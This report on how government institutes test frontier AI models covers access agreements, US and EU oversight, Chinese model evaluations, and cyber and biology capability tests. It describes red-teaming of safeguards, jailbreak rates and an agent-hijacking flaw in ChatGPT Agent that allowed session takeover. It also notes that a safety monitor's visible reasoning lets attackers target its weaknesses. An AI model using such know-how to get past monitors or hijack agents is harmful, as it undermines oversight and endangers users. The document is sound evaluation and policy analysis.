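The centre's most recent evaluation of a Chinese model, done jointly with the UK institute, was narrower still. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and before the weights were public. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

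K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed explained that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so an average of 17 steps does not amount to half an attack. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

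Moonshot has since released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described in late November as the largest open model in the world. As of early December, the US centre did not appear to have published an evaluation of it. On one public index it took 93 days to match an American closed model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but on another it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. Until an institute tests K3.1 Pro, figures like these are enough to show that testing it should be a high priority.

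### Criticisms of the comparisons

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the argument, but several of the objections deserve an answer.

The centre compared DeepSeek with four reference models, of which only gpt-oss was open-weight. Hartford was wrong to complain that it had included no other open models, such as Meta's Llama, but one is not many. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a jailbreak works on 94% of requests to a Chinese open model, 60% to an American open model and 5% to American closed ones. The gap between the Chinese model and the closed ones is then 89 points, but 55 of those points also separate the American open model from the closed ones. An institute should therefore include several open models from different countries and report each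 one's score. The GLM-5.2 assessment included more Chinese open models, but the American models in its safeguard tests, versions of Opus and GPT-5.5, were closed.

For its 2026 cost comparison, the centre published its rule for choosing the reference model. The rule excluded American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The centre therefore compared DeepSeek with its strongest American competitor on price, so a convenient choice of reference model is unlikely to explain the finding that DeepSeek was usually cheaper.

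Hartford's second objection was that the centre had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's own service, which sends prompts to China, and weights that run on a user's computer and send nothing. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that the centre ran downloaded weights, so the tests did not mix the two. The objection applies more to the conclusions, because NIST warned of risks to consumers, many of whom use DeepSeek's app, which the centre had not tested. The GLM-5.2 assessment is more careful and includes a warning that tests through a company's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

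The safeguard tests compare Chinese models run without added filters with American services that have their filters on. The centre's reason is that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves or buy access to Opus get the models in these forms. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between those two options, but it is a poor measure of which developer trained its model more carefully.

For the capability tests, however, the centre had the American models' outer filters switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. Ordinary customers cannot switch these filters off, so an institute working only from public information would probably have measured a smaller American lead.

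Outsiders also can't repeat all of the work. Hartford objected to the private benchmarks, although keeping questions secret is the simplest way to stop them from leaking into training data. Secrecy about the reference models is harder to defend. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes compared K3's 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for top American models they did not name. The highest ExploitBench score in the GLM-5.2 assessment, published six days earlier, was 57.2%. Readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from newer models and how much from changes in the set-up. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24% between the two reports.

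The charge of political purpose seems partly true, since the White House ordered the work and Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the measurements wrong. The centre has since published results that favour Chinese companies, including DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also fixed its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the unflattering ones afterwards, though it could still have favoured the kinds of task that American models do well from the start.

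Outside checks are more convincing than any of this. The UK institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks is consistent with the US centre's cyber result for GLM-5.2. A Mozilla report put the general lag of Chinese open models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The US centre's estimate for V4 Pro is longer, at eight months, and includes tests of abstract reasoning and software engineering on which that model did badly. A lag in months always depends on the choice of tasks, so institutes should name the tasks whenever they quote one.

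The political tests are the weakest part of the American reports. Counting Communist Party narratives is a reasonable way to look for Chinese influence, but the centre ran no matching test for American official positions. The results also can't show a trend, because the centre used a larger set of questions to test Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, and CAISI (2025) warned against comparing those scores directly with DeepSeek's.

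In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in several languages, and varied the information the models had about the person asking. The answers were more mixed than the common view of Chinese models suggests. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the evidence. An institute that tests models in only one language and with one phrasing could easily miss this variation.

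### How public evaluations go wrong

The easiest mistake is to copy a developer's score. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as American models released two months before it, while the US centre's tests put it level with one released eight months before. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the centre found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Both developers may have reported accurate numbers, since the centre reproduced the scores it checked and the disagreement came mostly from tests the developers had not reported. An institute can catch the mistake by marking every figure in a draft as measured or copied. If the copied figures are consistently more flattering, the draft reflects the developer's choice of tests.

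It is harder to spot when an institute tests a hosted version and reports the result as if it applied to the weights. Suppose a company's service blocks 80 of 100 dangerous requests, but 70 of those blocks come from a separate filter that is not part of the download. An institute that tests only the service will report that the model answers 20 requests in 100, while someone who runs the weights at home will get answers to 90. A hosted version can also seem less capable than the weights if a cheap host compresses the model heavily. A score that changes from one host to another is a sign of these problems. The institute can correct for them by repeating a sample of the tests on its own copy as soon as the weights come out. The assessment of K3 needed this more than most, because the weights were due within days.

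Adoption is hard to measure from public information because download counts are public but user numbers usually aren't. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, according to Hugging Face data cited in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). That figure excludes closed models, which aren't downloaded. Even among open models, share of downloads may differ from share of use, since one company might download a model once and serve a million customers, while another's software downloads it again every night for a test.

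Growth rates can mislead even more. MEXC also reported that DeepSeek's downloads rose by nearly 1,000% and those of Alibaba's Qwen models by 135%. If DeepSeek had started the year at one million downloads and Qwen at 20 million, DeepSeek would have added nearly ten million and Qwen 27 million. An institute should give the starting number with every percentage and describe the figures as downloads. To make claims about use, it also needs other evidence, such as a survey of companies or traffic figures from the services that host the model.

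## Obtaining access by agreement, and what happens without it

A tester who buys access to a closed model may end up measuring a different one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a protection that passed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). An institute that paid for Fable and asked it to plan a cyberattack might have measured Opus instead. To measure Fable itself, the institute would have needed an agreement with Anthropic to switch the protection off.

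### What a developer can share

| What the developer shares | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| An early version | What will the model be able to do on release day, and is there time to fix anything? |
| A version without safeguards | What could someone do with the model after getting past its refusals and filters? |
| Permission to train the model further | How much more could it do after specialised training? |
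| Visible reasoning (the text in which a model works through a problem) | Did it fail for lack of skill, or hold back? |
| Details of safeguards | Where would a patient attacker get through? |
| Internal test results | Did the institute get as much out of the model as the developer did? |
| Usage data | What do people use the system for, and how often does it go wrong? |
| Staff time | Is a surprising result a discovery or a mistake in the set-up? |

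After its first year of testing, AISI asked developers for the version of the model that customers would get and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions even when they are harmful. It also asked for the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, and for regular conversations with the engineers who knew the model best.

The helpful-only version matters because a refusal and a lack of ability can look the same in a score. In a hypothetical test, the release version completes 3 of 50 steps in planning an attack and the helpful-only version completes 30. A tester with only the release version would see 47 failures, without knowing that safeguards blocked 27 of those steps and the model couldn't do the other 20. If someone publishes a working jailbreak after release, the helpful-only score becomes the better guide to the danger.

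Inside knowledge of safeguards also makes attacks on them more efficient. When the UK institute tested the protections on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it had helpful-only versions and could read the safety monitor's reasoning. It found more than a dozen weaknesses, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A tester who can read why a monitor let one request through can aim the next attempt at the same weakness. An outsider would have to guess, and might give up before finding a weakness that a criminal with more time would find.

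That year, the US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, could let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI released fixes within one business day.

A developer can provide internal results and some staff time with little effort, and these can save an institute from embarrassing errors. If the institute's agent solves 20% of a set of tasks and the developer's solves 45%, one of the developer's engineers may notice within an hour that the institute's tools return error messages in a format the model handles badly. But testers should finish a first run before they look at the developer's results. Otherwise they may stop adjusting the set-up as soon as their score matches the developer's, even if a better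 set-up would have scored higher.

Usage data is the hardest item for outsiders to reconstruct. Developers usually provide it as totals and categories they have chosen, and the institute can't count the underlying conversations itself. The institute should at least ask how the developer sorted the conversations and how many it left out.

A developer could also hand over a model that differs from the one it later sells, by accident or on purpose. The institute can check by repeating a sample of its tests on the public product soon after release. If the scores differ by a large amount, the developer should explain why.

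### What the agreements contain

The American institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they covered access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the new administration's directives. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

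Neither announcement gives a number of days, a computing budget or a rule on publication. Two other governments have each published the full text of an agreement. The UK's technology department, DSIT, released its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), and the Australian Government (2026) released its memorandum with Anthropic.

| Agreement | What the developer provides | Other terms |
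|---|---|---|
| US centre with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024 | Major new models before and after release | Joint research; feedback to the companies, in collaboration with the UK institute |
| US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models for evaluation before and after release | Testing in classified settings; experts from other agencies may take part |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models; information on capabilities and real-world effects | Lasts 36 months; not legally binding |
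| Australia with Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges; use of Anthropic's Economic Index | No legal effect |

These texts commit the companies to very little. The British text doesn't define "priority", so Google DeepMind could comply by providing a model either three months or three days before release. The Australian text doesn't mention access to models. Anthropic promised more in its own announcement, including joint safety and security evaluations with Australia's institute, but an official who wanted to hold the company to those promises would have to rely on that announcement.

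Under the British memorandum, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud are also to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and British scientists get priority access to the company's research tools. The memorandum rules out any advantage or disadvantage in procurement, but a department that hopes to use a company's products may still find it awkward to complain about late access to the company's models.

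A useful agreement would be more specific about at least six things.

AISI's light checks and the manual work that follows can together take four weeks. If access begins 30 days before release, the results could arrive on day 28, leaving the company two days to act on them. A deep assessment lasting several weeks wouldn't fit. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy", a similar model that is ready earlier, but it hadn't settled how similar the two would have to be. An agreement should set a minimum number of days of access before release and require the developer to report any change it makes to the model after testing starts.

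**Computing budget.** Suppose testers want to run 200 tasks ten times each, and each attempt uses two million tokens. That makes four billion tokens, or $40,000 at an invented price of $10 per million. The developer may waive the bill, but its limit on speed can matter more. At 200,000 tokens a minute the work takes

4,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 20,000 minutes,

or nearly 14 days, about half of a 30-day window. Doubling the limit would save a week.

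Security matters to both sides because testing gives the institute access to an unreleased product and exposes its secret questions to the developer. AISI assigns separate code names to each company and each testing exercise, and only staff on a named list can see the material. In return, it wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests. But without logs, a developer can't help reconstruct what happened if a test goes wrong, so the two sides might agree that the institute will keep them.

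**Who sees the findings.** Under the American agreements, evaluators from across government may take part in testing, and a task force of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. The agreement should name these agencies, because a developer will want to know who they are, especially if one can restrict its products. It should also cover findings that the institute can't fully explain to the company because they draw on secret intelligence, a problem AISI was still working on when it described its methods.

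Developers with a right to comment on a draft can catch mistakes, such as a wrong version number or a tool that was switched off. Five working days would be enough to point these out and mark trade secrets. Without a deadline, the right to comment becomes a veto. An institute can watch for this by keeping every draft and checking whether unfavourable findings disappear after the developer has read them.

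**Publication.** Google DeepMind (2025) promised joint reports with the UK institute as part of their research partnership. Joint reports work well for new methods, where both sides contribute ideas. An assessment of Google's model would be more convincing if the institute wrote it alone, and the agreement should allow that.

### Confidentiality in the American bills

S. 3952 and H.R. 9363 would both protect what developers share, but in different ways. S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill, would exempt content that the company labels confidential from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. Existing law already lets agencies withhold confidential business information, but an agency may have to defend that decision before a judge. Under S. 3952, a judge would have much less to review because the company's own label would trigger the exemption.

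The bill also allows only the company and the centre to access confidential content. Read literally, that would stop the centre from showing a developer's safeguard design to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the UK institute, although experts from other agencies currently take part in the centre's tests. The clause has no exception for a company that consents, but a company could get round it by leaving the material unmarked or giving it to the other agency directly.

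The director of NIST could still release aggregated information with the names removed. But few companies build frontier models, and an average can hide the result people most need to know. If three companies' models help with 10%, 15% and 65% of dangerous requests, the average is 30%, and a hospital choosing between them couldn't tell from that figure which one to avoid.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) protects more information. Its exemption covers anything a developer shares for the centre's work, whether or not the developer calls it confidential. The centre can make that information public only with the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the developer's related activity. The director may publish the centre's own evaluations but doesn't have to. Findings from testing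 a shared model draw on the developer's material, so a cautious lawyer might ask for consent before every report.

Suppose a frontier developer shares with the centre internal tests in which its chatbot encouraged self-harm in 40 of 10,000 conversations. The centre could not publish that figure without permission, and a state regulator could not base a rule for the company on it. The House text has no exception for a regulator that obtains the same document another way, so the company might argue that sharing it with the centre barred every regulator from using it. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by adding a one-sentence exception.

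The argument for these clauses is that a company's lawyers would otherwise block it from sharing the information, so the government would have nothing to disclose to the public anyway. This is persuasive for information about unreleased models and the details of safeguards, which would help attackers if it leaked, but much weaker for evidence that a product is already hurting people. If the clauses made an exception for serious danger to the public and expired after a set time for everything else, companies would still have most of their incentive to share.

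### Whether developers keep their promises

Developers have cooperated a good deal. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how consultations grew into continuing access for both institutes at various stages of a model's development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, lists the company among the first to sign voluntary agreements with such bodies. These are the participants' own accounts, but the specific flaws and quick repairs they describe make it hard to dismiss the cooperation as publicity.

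Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected American organisations could use the model at first. A later review could still find problems, as eWeek notes, but it would come too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic had given the same institute unreleased configurations and data on its filters about a year earlier, so past cooperation does not guarantee access to the next model.

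The company may have had less choice than it seems. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that it is unclear whether the new American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might have to refuse the British government access to keep its commitments to the American government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier models as something that AI companies settle case by case while governments try to regain some control.

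Chinese developers are mostly outside these arrangements. A source familiar with the American talks told Axios that companies cooperate to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). An institute can test most Chinese models once their weights are released, but it has no chance to ask for repairs before anyone can download them.

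Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from this. The US centre's 40 evaluations include some it ran after release, and it hasn't published how many models it asked for. Neither the British nor the Australian memorandum requires a record of requests and replies. An institute should keep one anyway, with the date of each request, the date access began, the version supplied and anything the developer refused.

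With such a record, the institute could report how often developers gave each kind of access, not only whether they complied. For example, if developers released 12 models in a year, the institute might get some access to nine before release, at least 20 days with five, and a version without safeguards for three. The developers would then have complied 75%, 42% or 25% of the time, depending on what they had promised, and a company that had made a vague promise could cite the highest figure.

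Without an access agreement, the institute can still test the public product, and it should tell readers which questions it could not answer as a result. It shouldn't default to a low-risk rating when a developer refuses access.

### The American events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, and the American government began to take a closer interest in releases. On June 2 the White House issued the executive order described earlier, which offers developers a voluntary government review of up to 30 days. The director of the NSA decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The review takes place before a developer releases a covered model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose these partners together.

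The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers three days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be some time before its public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to a commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong. The order requires protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, and it covers the risk of leaks by insiders. It is narrower than the centre's agreements because it focuses on cyber risks, while the agreements also let testers examine biological and chemical risks.

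Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used compulsory export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cyber, biology and AI research, on June 9. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality on that scale. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days.

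Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default" but described its decision as the best way to reach a wider release, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

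Commerce gave Anthropic a legally binding order after the release, whereas OpenAI received a request before release and agreed to it, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The administration completed its voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but has kept the text secret.

### The argument that this is licensing

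Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in Lawfare in October. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, his earlier and longer piece for the think tank, argues that no single step creates a licence but that the steps together amount to one. The government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets early access and, in practice, decides when the public can use it. The action against Anthropic showed other companies what the government could do to them, and OpenAI's wait for clearance showed that they were taking this into account.

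Conner is a critic of the president, but people with different politics reached the same conclusion. As early as June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order an involuntary system of licensing or prior approval.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and the Commerce Department took its June 12 action under export-control rules that predate the order. The action is therefore compatible with the clause, although Conner sees a stark contradiction. That compatibility offers little reassurance to a company deciding whether it can safely refuse.

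The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, views the order more favorably. Companies had already begun giving trusted defenders early access to models with strong hacking abilities, and the order made this a standard process. On this view, GPT-5.6 is an example of a careful release, and a 12-day delay is a small drawback compared with the benefit of letting defenders prepare.

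Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, so it is unclear whether "licensing" is the right word. One order and one request in a single month are also weak evidence of a permanent system. But the American process gives developers less protection than an ordinary licence, because they can't count on the published criteria, deadline and way to appeal that a licence normally comes with. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about the export order, arguing that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

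Some critics want more compulsion. Olaizola Rosenblat argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (June 2026) that the order built the structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary system that works after the fact, and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. These critics mostly dislike power without rules, and a law could supply the rules.

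The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and there are no public criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more modest change, in which government-funded research centres would check the assessments and NIST would publish the criteria. The checks would take extra time, which is scarce in a 30-day window.

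The episode also creates a problem for the US centre, which belongs to the same department that issued the June 12 directive. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards is showing its most alarming results to colleagues of the people who can take the product off the market. H.R. 9363's ban on using shared information to regulate might help if courts treated an export restriction as regulation, but the government might then be unable to act on the most dangerous thing a test had found.

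### Compulsory powers in the EU

Unlike the American institutes, the European Commission has statutory power to compel access to models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access through a programming interface or to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Providers can challenge its decisions in court.

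The Commission can fine a company for refusing access or giving incomplete or misleading information, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The memorandum between Britain and Google DeepMind contains no penalty for refusing access or giving such information.

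Compulsion, unlike an agreement, therefore requires unwilling companies to take part, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. It also sets a known penalty for refusal and prevents a company from ending the arrangement because it disliked the last report.

The EU AI Act does not guarantee the Commission access to models before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that an unreleased model is outside the Commission's authority, even if its own engineers use it every day. The UK institute has no legal power over developers, yet it has tested models that the Commission might have to go to court to see.

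The loss of candour is harder to measure. When a wrong answer can lead to a fine, companies have good reason to send questions to their lawyers and answer only what the Commission asked. An engineer who would have mentioned an odd result in conversation may not put it in writing. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent came from sustained technical work with people who had no power to punish OpenAI, and the exchange could have been slower and more guarded with an enforcer. But the Commission's powers are only four months old, so this is mostly a prediction. The American case shows that companies may also have reason to be guarded in a voluntary system if another part of the government can act without clear rules.

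A country could reduce the conflict between compelling companies and winning their cooperation by giving the two jobs to separate bodies. A regulator would have the power to require only notice of a coming release, a minimum testing period and truthful answers about serious incidents. An institute outside the regulator would handle voluntary access, such as early research versions and informal talks with engineers, under confidentiality terms that lapse when it finds an immediate danger. Companies would know in advance which conversations could lead to a penalty, and the institute would no longer have to bargain for the few days of access that matter most.

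## Designing and running capability tests

An institute with access to a model still needs a question specific enough to test. For example, testers can find out whether people with no training in computer security could use the model to break into a small company's network, because that question specifies the attackers, the skill they lack and their target. No test score could settle the broader question of whether the model is "dangerous".

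### From a question to a test

Getting from such a question to a result takes seven steps:

1. Describe who could do what harm, and by what route.
2. Find the hard steps on that route, where such people usually fail.
3. Build tasks that need the same skills as the hard steps.
4. Give the tasks to people or older models to get a baseline.
5. Fix the elicitation and the budget for each attempt.
6. Run every task several times.
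7. Grade the results and read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did.

AISI uses the term risk modelling for working out the routes to harm. Some invented figures show why the hard steps matter most. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the fourth 20% of the time. If the steps don't affect one another, the chance of completing all four is

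0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15.

A model that made the three easy steps certain would raise the overall chance of success from 15% to only 20%, while one that raised success at the hard step to 80% would raise it to 58%. Testers who built their tasks around the easy steps would give the first model an alarming score and could miss the second model's larger effect.

For the most serious harms, testers can't use the real step as a task, so they need a harmless substitute that requires the same skill. Experts should then check the substitute. If people who can do the real work keep failing it, or beginners pass it easily, it is measuring something other than that skill.

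The prompts also depend on the attacker. When the concern is misuse by inexperienced people, AISI suggests taking prompts from their recorded conversations, since an expert's prompt would draw out help that a beginner wouldn't know how to ask for. AISI has also found that results vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't justify skipping the others.

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If novices with a search engine score 55%, the model adds little, but if they score 5%, it may add a great deal. Baselines are easy to get wrong, because volunteers who are badly paid or short of time will give up early and make the model look stronger than it is.

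The institute should also decide before the run what result would be worrying. Suppose novices solve 3 of 20 tasks and experts solve 14, and the testers agree that a model solving 10 or more will go on to expert red-teaming. If the model then solves 11, the testers cannot raise the limit to 12 after seeing the score. AISI aims in the long term to set such limits for every capability it links to severe harm.

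### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | Main cost | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Writing good questions and checking the automatic grader | For a first look at many models or many subjects |
| Agent tasks in simulated environments | Building the environment, computing power, reading transcripts | When the harm depends on a model acting by itself over many steps |
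| Uplift studies | Months of work by participants and supervisors | When a decision depends on what people could do with the model's help |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | The time of skilled attackers | Before release, while the developer can still make repairs |

Question sets are the quickest tests, and testers can run one within a few days. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but open answers reveal more about what a model knows. AISI has language models grade open answers against marking guides written by experts, and calibrates these graders with scores from human experts. It still advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they don't resemble the way people use a model.

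For agent tasks, testers put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work over many turns. A common format is capture the flag, in which the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Grading is simple because the agent either finds the text or doesn't. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average computing cost of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000. Paying specialists to build and check the tasks could easily cost more.

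Of the four methods, only uplift studies measure what people can do. They are also the slowest, so an institute can run them only for its most important questions.

Testers usually turn safeguards off to measure a model's capabilities, but they must leave them on when red-teaming the safeguards themselves. AISI's experts either work through the defined steps of a particular crime or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will go. They usually try each scenario only once, so a failed attack is poor evidence that the safeguards are strong, although a single success is enough to reveal a weakness.

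Institutes often combine several kinds of test on one model. The UK institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5, for example, included benchmark tasks, simulated attacks and an assessment of safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### The UK cyber evaluation of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and UK AISI tested it on short and long cyber tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

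The longer test used The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) modelled on a company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

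The three complete runs raise that average a good deal. They account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. The model sometimes took over the whole network and otherwise stopped not much further than halfway, but a reader who saw only the average might think it always got two-thirds of the way.

As with Kimi K3, the share of steps completed overstates how much of the attack a model has done. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on its ranges, covers seven earlier models. In the best single run, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the paper equates this with about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need (43%). The institute's article on Mythos Preview puts the expert's time for the whole attack at 20 hours. The hours are estimates, so the number of steps is safer to quote.

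The institute also used a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of the network and didn't finish, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems. Testers can avoid this problem by adding runs that start past the point where the model gets stuck.

The institute later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial attack, in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. But an institute that tested only the first version would have told its government that no model could complete Cooling Tower.

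Because the ranges had no active defenders, UK AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks, as it later did for Kimi K3. It plans to build harder ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

### An uplift study in biology

A model that answers biology questions well might still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without their safety filters.

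Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers preregistered completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome, and the people who judged success didn't know which group a participant was in.

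| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no measurable difference to the main outcome, but so few people finished in either group that the study could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, the expected number of people finishing would have been about ten instead of five, and a trial of this size would fail to confirm such a difference more than half the time.

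The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, although the plausible range ran from a reduction of a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. The study would have been nearly uninformative if it had recorded only completion, so other institutes should record stages as well.

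The way participants used the models also lowered the results. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes in a task requiring detailed design work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see AI as less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

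The trial is strong evidence about novices using the models of mid-2025, but models have improved a great deal since then. It also can't settle what a trained biologist could do with the same help. Repeating it for each new model would be very expensive. The schedule had 39 sessions of four hours, which comes to nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone attends:

153 × 39 × 4 = 23,868.

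A cheaper design has participants work only on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 57 novices. Ten answered written questions over two months, and the other 47, who had programming experience, did longer computer tasks, typically one each. Such a study can test whether novices get better answers with AI, but not whether they have the manual skill that made the laboratory work hard. An institute could use computer-based studies to follow new models and run laboratory studies only when a model does much better on them.

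### The International Network's exercise on agents

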